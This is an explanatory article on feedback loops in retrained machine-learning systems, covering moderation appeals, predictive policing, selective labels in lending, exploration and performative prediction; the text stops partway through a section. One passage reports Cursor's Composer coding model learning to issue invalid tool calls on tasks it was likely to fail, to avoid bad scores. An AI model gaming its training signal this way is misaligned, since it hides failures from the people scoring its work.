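# Feedback loops in self-correcting machine-learning systems: does data selection keep them on their stated purpose?

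## What a self-correcting system is and what it may be correcting towards

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. Many companies release a model, collect data on how it performs in use, and train the next version on those data, with the stated aim of removing its errors. A self-correcting system is one that its makers run in this way. Examples include systems for credit scoring, recommendation feeds, content moderation and coding assistance.

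The system affects the data that come back to it. A lender learns about repayment only from people to whom it lent money, and a video site sees reactions only to the videos it showed. This cycle, in which a system's outputs affect the data used to train its next version, is called a feedback loop. The EU AI Act's accuracy rules, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, will require makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations".

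### One turn of the loop

One example is a service that flags false claims on a social network and learns from appeals. The company's engineers choose which version of a model to deploy, and its managers choose where it runs. The model reads each new post and estimates the probability that the post makes a false claim. Someone at the company also sets a threshold, say 0.8, above which the service attaches a warning. That threshold is a business decision about how many wrong warnings to accept in order to catch more falsehoods.

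Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same division of labour, in which one model predicts, for instance, whether a post is hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. People seldom review a prediction before the system acts on it. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms and found that software enforced the vast majority.

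Next the service records what happened. Engineers decide what to log, which will include warnings, clicks and appeals but not whether the claim was true, because nothing in the product measures that. A selection rule then determines which records enter the next round of training. The rule may be a filter, a threshold, a user's click or a reviewer's choice. In the flagging service, posters do most of the selecting, because a post gets a second look only if its author appeals. At Meta, software does part of the selecting. It ranks posts for human review by severity, how fast they spread and how likely they are to break the rules, and Meta trains its technology on every decision the reviewers make. If the current model estimates the likelihood of a violation, a post that it wrongly rates as harmless has less chance of reaching a reviewer who could correct the rating.

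Small choices at this step can redirect training. Cursor makes a code editor with its own coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training loop that takes about five hours to go from collecting users' reactions to releasing a new version. Their pipeline at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Because a failed task earned a bad score and an invalid call earned none, training pushed Composer towards issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and scoring them as failures.

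A person or an automated process supplies a recorded label for each selected post, the value in the data that stands in for the truth. In the flagging service, this label is a reviewer's ruling to uphold or reverse the warning under the company's guidelines. Engineers turn the labels into a correction signal, the score that marks some outputs as better than others. They might count each reversed warning as an error and every other warning as a success, including those nobody contested. Software then adjusts the model to improve that score.

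Before the new version is released, a team evaluates it and someone decides whether it passes. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only once it consistently outperforms current methods. Accuracy in this test means agreement with those reviewers. Meta's experts also write the policies, train the models and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

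The same selection can affect the test data. *Venire* (2024), which presents a review tool for community moderators, points out that moderators choose the cases they want to decide. A test set drawn from their logs cannot show how well a model would do on the cases they skipped. Once the new version passes whatever test there is, the company deploys it and the loop starts again.

### Truth, label and stated purpose

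Ground truth is the fact or quantity that the system should get right, whether or not anyone records it. For the flagging service, it is whether the claim in the post is false. The industry also uses the phrase for a recorded label. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard from ISO/IEC, defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for an item of labelled data, and adds that this need not match the real-world value. A company can therefore be correct under the standard when it reports that its model matches the ground truth, but a reader can take this to mean that the model is right about the real world.

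The stated purpose is what the maker publicly says the system is for, such as accuracy or truth. The label can differ from that purpose at the design stage, before any loop begins. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a widely used American health-care algorithm that was meant to find patients with high needs. Its designers used the cost of past care as the label, and as a result the algorithm favoured white patients over Black patients.

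Appeals are a limited remedy because, although people outside the company decide whether to contest a warning, the company usually rules on the appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes a reversal as the platform's own concession, made under the same policy, training and tooling as the original decision. It also warns that appeals are a severely selected sample, which European Commission figures support. According to the Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions inside the platforms over about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. The Commission's public database lists about 3.7 billion decisions for a single six-month period. The periods and services covered differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that users contest roughly one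 decision in a hundred, which makes the 30% reversal rate weak evidence about the rest.

Even an outside reviewer may judge something other than what a system is meant to learn. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that settles disputes between users and social platforms, and its reviewers judge whether a platform followed its own policies. In Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the reviewers sided with the platforms in 69% of 310 disputes over alleged misinformation left online, which does not mean they found the posts true. Procedure can also determine the label. Of roughly 9,100 decisions that went against the platforms, about four in five were defaults, which the Centre issued because the platform had not sent the content. A model trained to treat "overturned" as a sign of a moderation mistake would mostly learn which content the platforms had failed to send.

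A hypothetical example shows how this affects the flagging service's measure of error. In January the service flags 1,000 posts. Large publishers wrote 100 of them, and private users wrote the other 900, 150 of which were true. The publishers have staff to handle appeals and appeal all 100 of their warnings, while the private users appeal none. Reviewers reverse all 100 because their guidelines tell them to accept an established publisher's word. Engineers then retrain the model, and it stops flagging the publishers. In February the same mix of posts arrives and nobody appeals. The number of reversed warnings, the service's only measure of error, drops from 100 to zero.

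A real mistake here is a true post with a warning or a false post without one. The number of real mistakes among these 1,000 posts depends on how many of the publishers' 100 posts were true, which nobody recorded. The log is identical in all three cases below. If 90 of the publishers' posts were true, retraining cut the mistakes from 240 to 160. If 50 were true, there were 200 mistakes both before and after. If only 10 were true, mistakes rose from 160 to 240, and the service had moved towards a stakeholder-favoured output, meaning one that an interested party, here the publishers, prefers for reasons other than its truth.

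So "error" inside the loop means disagreement with the correction signal. A fall in measured error shows only that the system has moved closer to that signal.

### Retraining as repeated fitting

A probability distribution gives the share of each kind of case among all the cases that could turn up, such as the share of vaccine posts that come from private users. A loss is a number that grows as the model's output departs from the recorded label. A reward is a number that grows as the output improves by some scorer's standard. Training searches for the settings that make the average loss as low, or the average reward as high, as possible.

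Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, use $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when someone deploys a model with settings $\theta$. Let $D$ take in the selecting and labelling as well. Retraining is then the same fitting step over and over:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

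Under this formula, the system deploys the current model $\theta_t$, gathers the records $z$ that its use produces, and chooses as the next model the one with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on those records. The ground truth has no separate term in the formula and affects the choice only by shaping $D$. The people who set the threshold, the selection rule and the guidelines also shape $D$.

### Five places where a decision feeds back

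*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision alters. It checks the scheme against 27 papers on automated decisions.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system at all | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that mishears them, and its new data come from native speakers |
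| Individual | The person's real characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The measurements of the person that the model reads | A borrower repays a loan and the borrower's credit score rises |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns about the skills of only those candidates it hired |
| Outcome | The outcome itself, before anyone observes it | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default likelier |

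Predictive policing, where officers register crime mainly in the districts they patrol, is a well-known example of an ML model loop. Several loops can run at once, and lending can have all five types. Some also have a form termed "adversarial", in which the people affected react strategically. For example, a college may not be able to tell whether an applicant drilled for the admissions test, which changes only the feature (the test score), or studied the subject, which changes the real characteristic (how well prepared the student is).

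The type of loop matters because some loops remove errors and others create them. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender that decides whether to show one item, such as a video, to each of 1,000 users in two groups and retrains after every round. In the version with a feature loop, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recommendations brought in new, accurate data on what those users clicked, and the bias had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps.

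In the outcome version, the model began unbiased, but a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20% and the lack of one lowered it by 20%. After about 10,000 steps, the model predicted clicks well, but its predictions had settled roughly 0.2 above actual interest for the keener group and 0.2 below it for the other. The parameters are illustrative, so the simulation does not measure how common either result is in practice. It does show that retraining on new data can make a model's estimates of interest more or less accurate.

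### Dampening and amplifying

In systems theory, feedback is negative when it dampens a disturbance and positive when it amplifies one, whether or not the result is desirable. Let $e_t$ be the system's error against the ground truth in round $t$, and suppose that each round multiplies it by a constant $k$, so that $e_{t+1} = k\,e_t$. With $k = 0.5$, an error of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4, then 0.2, and keeps approaching zero. With $k = 1.5$, it grows. The voice assistant's error grows this way if each loss of non-native speakers makes it worse for those who remain. Error also grows in a language model that loses variety as it trains on its own text, which researchers call model collapse.

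The labels are less clear-cut outside such simple equations. Pagan and colleagues note that negative feedback does not guarantee stability. With $k = -1.5$, for example, each correction overshoots by more than the last. Positive feedback can also settle when something in the system saturates. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a loop settles, and whether it settles somewhere desirable.

That second condition is the one a dampening loop can fail without any outward sign. Suppose the correction signal leans away from the truth by a fixed amount $b$ in every round, as the reviewers' deference to publishers might make it do:

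$$e_{t+1} = k\,e_t + b$$

With $k = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the error falls from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.275, and eventually settles at $b/(1-k) = 0.2$. The loop is stable and improves every round, but it will never reach the truth. The company can publish the improvement each quarter, but its figures won't show the bias because it measures error with the same biased signal. Under what conditions does such a loop approach the truth, and how would an outsider know?

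## When outcomes are recorded only where the system acts

A system can draw wrong conclusions from accurate records if its own decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. A lender sees repayments only from the people it lent to. A judge who jails a defendant before trial does not learn whether the defendant would have offended on release, and a hospital has a firm diagnosis only for the patients it tested. Researchers call outcomes recorded in this way selective labels.

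Predictive policing shows the problem in its simplest form. The software uses past incidents to estimate where crime will happen next, and police patrol accordingly. Residents report some incidents regardless of where officers patrol, but officers discover others only where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out how the discovered incidents affect the estimate.

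### Two areas and one officer

In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and visits one of them each day. The aim is to give each area a share of the visits equal to its share of the crime. They generously assume that on any visit, the officer discovers an incident with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate, $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$. The officer therefore records nothing falsely and overlooks nothing out of prejudice, so any error must come from the choice of which area to visit.

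An urn of coloured balls represents the records. It starts with $n_r$ red balls for past incidents in A and $n_b$ black balls for past incidents in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If the officer finds an incident there, the officer adds one more ball of that colour. The share of red balls, $x$, is both the system's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A.

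Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate $\lambda$. A new incident in A has probability $x\lambda$ and one in B has probability $(1-x)\lambda$, so the chance that the next recorded incident comes from A is simply $x$. If the urn holds $N$ balls, the expected share of red after the next addition is

$$\frac{xN + x}{N+1} = x$$

On average, then, new data do not change the estimate. If the estimate is 0.9 and the true value is 0.5, nine out of ten new incidents will still come from A and seem to confirm the estimate. Chance variation moves the share up or down in the early rounds, but each added ball changes it less as the urn fills, and the share settles.

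The share of red balls settles at a random draw from the distribution $\text{Beta}(n_r, n_b)$, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends only on the two starting counts. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share is equally likely. Starting from a long history of records does not correct the split. In two areas of Oakland, California, the police records that Ensign and colleagues used held 609 and 379 past incidents. Even if crime in those two areas were identical, the urn would end up sending about 62% of patrols to the first, give or take three percentage points in 95% of runs. The areas' shared crime rate would affect only how quickly the urn reached its final split.

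With unequal rates, the chance that the next recorded incident comes from A is

$$\frac{x\lambda_A}{x\lambda_A + (1-x)\lambda_B}$$

If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and the counts start equal, the formula gives 47.6% for A, which is A's true share of crime. But as A's share of the records moves towards 47.6%, the officer visits A less often, and when A gets 47.6% of visits, the formula gives 45.2%. The one-point difference in crime rates is counted again in every round, so the estimate does not settle until A's share reaches zero. With probability 1, all patrols end up in B, which should get 52.4% of them.

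The collapse has probability 1, but it can take a very long time. By a rough calculation, this basic urn, starting with one ball of each colour, would need more than 30 billion recorded incidents before A's share drops to 10%. For areas this similar, the starting counts will dominate over any period that matters to a police force. The collapse comes much sooner if the crime rates differ more, or if the system discards old records, because each new record then carries more weight. PredPol, a widely used American program that marks squares of 500 by 500 feet for patrol, trains on a limited window of past data. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round. They set the true rates for the two Oakland areas at 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, estimated from public health data. Within 1,000 simulated days, the urn was sending all patrols to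 the first area, whose proper share was 56.7%.

### What residents' reports change

Reports from residents come in from both areas every day, wherever the officer goes. Let $w_r$ be the weight that the system gives to reports and $w_d = 1 - w_r$ the weight it gives to discoveries, and assume that residents report crime at its true rate. The share of patrols stops moving when it equals the share of new records that it produces:

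$$x = \frac{w_d\lambda_A x + w_r\lambda_A}{w_d\lambda_A x + w_d\lambda_B(1-x) + w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}$$

The report terms do not contain $x$, so records from A keep arriving even if the officer never goes there. A's share of patrols therefore cannot fall to zero, but it can still fall far below the right level. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 30% in B, A should get a quarter of the patrols. It gets none when the system uses only discoveries, 4.7% when reports carry a tenth of the weight, and 17.7% when they carry half. It reaches 25% only if the system ignores discoveries altogether. B's higher crime rate raises the number of discoveries there in two ways, because officers go to B more often and also find more on each visit.

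When crime rates are close, the remaining error is small. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, A gets 46.4% of patrols when it should get 47.6%. But Ensign and colleagues point out that police have little use for predictions when crime rates are nearly equal. They also regard truthful reporting as a strong assumption, since reporting varies by area and type of crime. Where residents distrust the police and seldom call, a system that relied on reports alone would underestimate crime.

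### The repair

The repair discards some discovered incidents before the model trains on them. After an incident in A, the software draws a second ball and adds the new record only if that ball belongs to B. After an incident in B, it does the reverse. A new record from A then has probability $x\lambda_A(1-x)$, and one from B has probability $(1-x)\lambda_B x$. Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, so new records arrive in the ratio $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ whatever the current estimate is.

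For example, if both areas have a crime rate of 10% and the officer spends 900 of 1,000 days in A, the officer discovers about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The filter keeps a tenth of the 90 and nine-tenths of the 10, which leaves nine from each. Survey statisticians make the same correction with Horvitz-Thompson estimation, which gives extra weight to people whom their sampling method was unlikely to reach. Residents' reports skip the filter because patrols do not produce them, and the software counts reports from the unvisited area at full weight to make up for the missing discoveries.

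The filter works only on the data, so a police force could apply it to prediction software whose internals it cannot see. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol's published algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each. Without the filter, the predicted split between areas varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct value. With it, the predicted split still varied noisily, but around the correct value.

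The repair depends on two conditions. Officers must discover crime at its true rate when they visit, and this condition fails if they are quicker to make arrests in some neighbourhoods. Every area must also have a known, nonzero chance of being visited. Weighting cannot correct for an area that officers never enter, because it has no discovered incidents to weight.

### Oakland, and what happened in the field

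The urn model grew out of a simulation that Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) and William Isaac published in 2016. As Lum recounts in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, they ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crimes. For comparison, they used public health surveys and census data to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Drug use was widespread across Oakland, but the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer neighbourhoods with large minority populations, where the police had recorded most of the drug crimes.

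Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because health surveys measure it independently of the police. About 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely to happen near home than dealing is. Lum also argued that the loop can start with unbiased data, because even representative records become unrepresentative if officers find additional crime wherever the software sends them.

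Field evidence on whether this condition holds for real patrols is mixed. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received at random either a map drawn by the algorithm or one drawn by a human analyst. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests inside the marked squares roughly doubled under the algorithm, but crime there also rose, and arrests per crime did not increase.

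The trial used only data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for arrests or for offences that police have discretion to pursue. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts who may have missed the same things. PredPol's founders conducted the research, according to The Markup (2021), a news organisation.

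*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measures how patrols affect the records. In November 2019, an American jurisdiction of over a million people changed the list of crimes used to generate its PredPol squares. The software kept calculating the old squares but stopped sending them to officers, which provided a comparison group with similar risk. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares, or nearly 30%. However, calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000 squares, against an average of 0.49, and there was weaker evidence that traffic incidents also rose.

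The software's inputs included both the serious crimes and the gunshot calls. A patrol lowers the next count of burglaries or robberies, which dampens the loop. It raises the count of gunshot calls, possibly because officers hear the shots or residents call when they see a patrol car nearby, and this amplifies the loop. Jabri concludes that the loop's direction depends on which crimes go into the prediction. This qualifies Lum and Isaac's account but doesn't refute it, since officers mostly have to go looking for drug offences.

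A feedback loop also depends on officers following the software. The Markup analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 police agencies and found that they fell most heavily on areas with many Black, Latino and poor residents. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in those areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Almost none of the departments would disclose how officers had responded to the predictions. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios, but not when recorded crime shifted to other areas and drew the police there. None of these studies followed a deployed system through repeated retraining with an independent measure of crime, so they cannot show how much feedback has distorted any real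 system's predictions.

### A lender whose records contain no mistakes

A fixed cut-off selects nothing below it, whereas in the urn model the officer always had some chance of visiting either area. In Jabri's jurisdiction, the software marked only the 24 highest-risk squares in each district, and many lenders approve everyone above a certain score and nobody below it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining can go badly wrong under such a rule.

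In their example, every applicant would repay. Applicants differ in one feature $x$, which is $-1$ for 90% of them and $1$ for the other 10%. The model has one adjustable number $\theta$, between 0 and a maximum $B$. It gives each applicant the score $\theta x$ and converts the score into a predicted probability of repayment, $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least zero, which means a predicted probability of at least 50%.

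If $\theta$ starts anywhere above zero, the lender approves only the applicants with $x = 1$, who all repay. A higher $\theta$ always brings their predicted probability of repaying closer to 100%, so training on these records sets $\theta$ to its maximum. With $B = 5$, the model gives approved applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else a 0.7% chance. Retraining again produces the same model. The lender sees no defaults and almost perfect predictions while it turns away 90% of its good customers. If every outcome had been recorded, training would have set $\theta = 0$ and the lender would have approved everybody.

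The example is artificial because one number determines the predictions for both groups, so greater confidence about one group lowers the prediction for the other. A model with a separate number for each group would avoid this, but the lender would have no records from the rejected group to set its number, so a low starting value would stay low.

A fairness check on the same records can be just as uninformative. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo consider a common test that compares the approval rates of qualified people in two groups. If an auditor runs it only on people the lender approved, the rate is 100% in both groups, so the measured gap is always zero.

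### Retraining against the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that uses the application forms of rejected applicants, so the lender does not have to approve more people. The lender sets a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on each rejected applicant's probability of repayment. Training uses the real outcome for approved applicants. For rejected applicants, it uses a penalty at least as large as the highest loss that any probability between $l$ and $u$ would give, so the model cannot score well by being confidently wrong about people whose repayment was never observed.

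Without further knowledge, the lender can conclude only that a rejected applicant's probability of repaying is between 0% and 100%. It can narrow that range if it knows how much the probability can differ between similar applicants. Suppose the probability changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between two applicants, and approved applicants of a certain type repay 80% of the time. A rejected applicant who differs from them by two units must then have at least a 50% probability of repaying.

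The method comes with a limit on how far it can stray. Call $\theta^{PS}$ the stable point, the model that retraining would reach and then leave unchanged if the lender could see every outcome. Suppose that retraining with full data would shrink the distance to that point by a factor $\eta < 1$ each round, and that the worst-case version of a round differs from the full-data version by at most $\kappa$. Then, in the long run,

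$$\|\theta_t - \theta^{PS}\| \le \frac{\kappa}{1-\eta}$$

This has the same form as the resting error $b/(1-k)$ of a loop with a steady bias, but here the bias comes from what the lender doesn't know about the applicants it rejects. For a standard scoring model, $\kappa$ is at most a constant times the average of $u - l$ over all applicants, counting approved ones as zero. This bound shrinks when the lender rejects fewer people or knows more about those it rejects. The result guarantees that the model stays within this distance, but not that it settles.

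A small distance can still leave the decisions wrong. With limits of 0 and 1, the method sets $\theta$ at about 0.1 instead of 5 in the 90% example. The predicted probability for the rejected group rises from 0.7% to 47%, which is much less wrong but still below the 50% approval threshold, so the lender keeps rejecting them all. If the lender knew that at least 12% of that group would repay, the method would set $\theta = 0$ and everyone would be approved. The lender cannot learn this from the records of approved applicants.

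The lending experiment gave better results because Valdrighi and colleagues supplied the method with such knowledge, specifying how fast repayment could change between similar applicants. They simulated 100,000 applicants a round for 400 rounds. Starting credit scores came from real American data, and scores then rose or fell in response to the lender's model. The average gap between the limits soon shrank to about 0.1. The resulting model performed about as well as one trained on every outcome and ended closer to the stable point than those from any rival method. Training on approved applicants alone ended further away, and adding records from earlier rounds barely helped, since the lender had selected those in the same way. A method that reweights cases by their chance of approval, as the policing repair does, diverged, probably because applicants below the cut-off had no chance of approval.

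Getting the rate of change wrong by 50% in either direction made almost no difference to performance. But a lender cannot learn that rate from approved applicants, because two very different patterns of repayment among rejected applicants would fit the same records. Either an expert must supply the rate, or the lender must approve some people at random to estimate it. When the researchers estimated the rate from 2,000 random approvals, they got 0.287 instead of the true 0.15, and the model's average loss rose by only 0.001.

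### Approving some cases the model would reject

Exploration means acting against the model's recommendation to see outcomes that would otherwise stay hidden. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, proved that, in their model, a lender that never explores persistently overestimates the scores that both good and bad borrowers tend to have, because it sees outcomes only for people above its cut-off and treats them as typical. As a result, it can set the cut-off too high and keep it there. A lender that gives everyone below the cut-off some chance of approval eventually gets the right estimate, but it will make some very bad loans along the way.

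Their bounded version limits those losses with a floor. The lender approves everyone above the cut-off, rejects everyone below the floor, and explores between the two by approving people with a small probability. When it updates its estimates, it uses every explored case but includes each case above the cut-off only with that same probability. Like the policing repair, this keeps the cases that the system favours from being over-represented in the data. The floor and the cut-off move as the estimates improve, and the lender can explore less as its errors shrink.

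In simulations, unlimited exploration corrected the estimates fastest and led to the fewest wrong decisions overall. But it did worst when Yang and colleagues weighted each mistake by how far the person was from the cut-off, which is closer to how a bank would count its losses. Bounded exploration corrected the estimates more slowly, but its weighted mistakes added up to less. It also needs enough people to explore. In a test on American census data that treated a high income as the favourable outcome, only 1,080 non-white people had a high income, and the estimate for them was still off when the data ran out. Correction may therefore take longest for the groups a system has the least data on.

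Intermediate actions, such as offering a small loan before a large one or an internship before a permanent job, reduce the cost further. They provide less reliable information, because someone who repays \$500 on time may still default on \$20,000. Yang and colleagues found that small loans corrected the estimates more slowly than full loans but could cost less in total, particularly when many applicants are unqualified and a failed full loan is far more expensive than a failed small one. All these tests used synthetic or existing data, and none involved new lending.

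### The objection that exploration costs too much

Many people would reasonably object to a court that released dangerous defendants at random to improve its data, because the victims of any new crime would not have agreed to the experiment. Lending has milder versions of this problem, since a borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan is left with debt and a damaged credit record.

The harm from not exploring is harder to see because there are no records about the people it affects. In the 90% example, nine out of ten applicants are refused loans they would have repaid, and the lender's accounts don't show it. When a lender explores, it approves some people it would otherwise have refused, without refusing anyone it would have approved.

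Exploration often costs less than it sounds, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of cases explored and hardly at all on population size. If 70% of rejected applicants would repay, 100 random approvals measure that figure to within about nine percentage points, whether the lender rejects 10,000 people a year or a million. If the loans are \$5,000 each and the lender loses everything on each default, the 100 approvals cost about \$150,000. With \$500 loans, they cost about \$15,000. Police can explore for even less money by spending some of their uncommitted time in areas that the software ranks low, although residents there may then face more stops.

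For bail or risky medical procedures, even a little random exploration may be unacceptable. Changes made for other reasons can sometimes substitute for it, as when the jurisdiction Jabri studied altered its list of crimes and left comparable squares without directed patrols. Otherwise, the institution must rely on worst-case training with expert-supplied limits, and its model can be no better than those limits.

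Bounded exploration has a similar gap below its floor, where the lender approves nobody. Yang and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that scores follow a curve with a single peak and, in their main analysis, that only one parameter of the curve is unknown. If people below the floor do not fit that curve, the lender will never see the outcomes needed to correct it. In the 90% example, a lender that set its floor just above the rejected group would explore for years and still reject everyone in that group.

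## When predictions change the outcomes they are checked against

Even the outcomes a lender does record can mislead it. If the lender charges a high interest rate because its model predicts default, the extra interest may cause the default. The record is accurate, but it doesn't show what the borrower would have done at an ordinary rate. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative, because acting on them changes the outcomes they predict.

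Acting on a prediction can make it come true or make it fail. When a video site predicts that people will watch a video and displays it prominently, more people watch it. When a navigation app predicts a clear road, drivers crowd onto it and the prediction fails. Fybish and Susnjak give a hospital example of each. A model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A model that predicts death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies. If engineers retrain on these records, the readmission model learns to rate similar patients as low-risk, while the death reinforces the mortality model's prediction.

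### The stable point and the best achievable model

Retraining comes to rest at a stable point, a model $\theta_{PS}$ that is already the best fit to the data its own use produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The model with the lowest average loss after deployment, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative optimum, satisfies a different equation:

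$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The search for a stable point compares models on fixed data, while the search for the optimum evaluates each model on the data that its own deployment would produce. Ordinary retraining can't make the second comparison because the company has data only from the model it deployed.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the same example works with two groups of readers. Without a model, 60% of the keen group and 40% of the other group would click on a news story. The model predicts a click rate of $0.5 + \theta$ for the keen group and $0.5 - \theta$ for the other. Its predictions affect which readers see the story first, so the actual click rates are $0.5 \pm (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)$, where $\mu = 0.1$ is the readers' own leaning and $\varepsilon = 0.3$ is the strength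 of the model's influence.

The stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.143$, where the model predicts that 64.3% of keen readers will click, and 64.3% do. The optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.25$, where the model predicts 75% but only 67.5% click. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because exaggerating the difference between the groups makes their behaviour differ more, and clicks are easier to predict when their probability is further from 50%.

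If the system is meant to measure readers' initial interest, the right answer is 60%. Both models miss it, and the one with the lower loss misses by more. "Best achievable" therefore means only the smallest prediction error, and a company can reduce that error by making people more predictable.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if three quantities are in the right proportion. Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, measures how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. Smoothness, $L$, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change. Curvature, $\gamma$, measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of its lowest point. The condition is

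$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma} < 1$$

If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and a shift of that size in the data moves the best-fitting model by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most this factor, and when it is below 1 they all converge to the same model. In the example of the two groups of readers, the factor is 0.3. Starting from $\theta = 0$, retraining gives 0.1, 0.13 and 0.139, and soon settles at about 0.143.

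Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to settle if the loss lacks smoothness or curvature, or if the sensitivity is too high. A clinical risk score with a treatment threshold can behave this way. Suppose that 40% of a group of patients would have a heart attack without treatment, that treatment halves the risk, and that doctors treat anyone with a score of 30% or more. The first model gives these patients a score of 40%, so doctors treat them and 20% have heart attacks. The retrained model gives them a score of 20%, so doctors stop treating them and the rate returns to 40%. The score keeps alternating between the two values with each retraining, and in every second round the patients go without a treatment they need. No finite sensitivity describes this system, because a tiny change in the score near the threshold changes the treatment of the whole group.

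Now suppose that doctors respond in proportion to the score, so that a score of $r$ leads to enough treatment to prevent a share $r$ of the heart attacks. The recorded rate is then $0.4(1-r)$, and retraining settles at a score of 28.6%. That is also the share of patients who go on to have heart attacks, so the score will look accurate in every check against the records. But the patients' risk without treatment is still 40%, so a doctor who treats them less because of the score will be making a mistake.

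*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes this result for clinical scores in general. Under suitable conditions, repeated updating produces a score that accurately estimates the risk after doctors have acted on that score. This is good enough if accuracy is the only aim, and it does no harm if nobody acts on the score. If the score guides treatment, one alternative is to keep using the old score and use the new one to guide additional treatment.

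A model that converges is not necessarily right. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable point lies within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of every optimum, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Stable points and optima therefore nearly coincide when the model barely affects the world, but the bound allows a wide gap when its influence is strong. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods that search for the optimum directly. Those methods would reduce prediction error, but in the example of the two groups of readers they would also move the model further from the readers' original interest.

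### The best case for retraining

The convergence condition covers models with limited influence, but a large platform may influence what people watch more than the videos themselves do. Moritz Hardt, who also worked on the 2020 paper, has since found a reason for optimism even then. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that when a platform deploys a predictor $h$, the average outcome for an item is

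$$\alpha f^* + \beta h$$

Here $f^*$ is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. Its strength is $\alpha$, and the strength of the feedback is $\beta$. In Hardt's example, the outcome is the time visitors spend watching a video, $f^*$ might be the video's quality, and $\beta h$ is the extra viewing time from displaying the video prominently.

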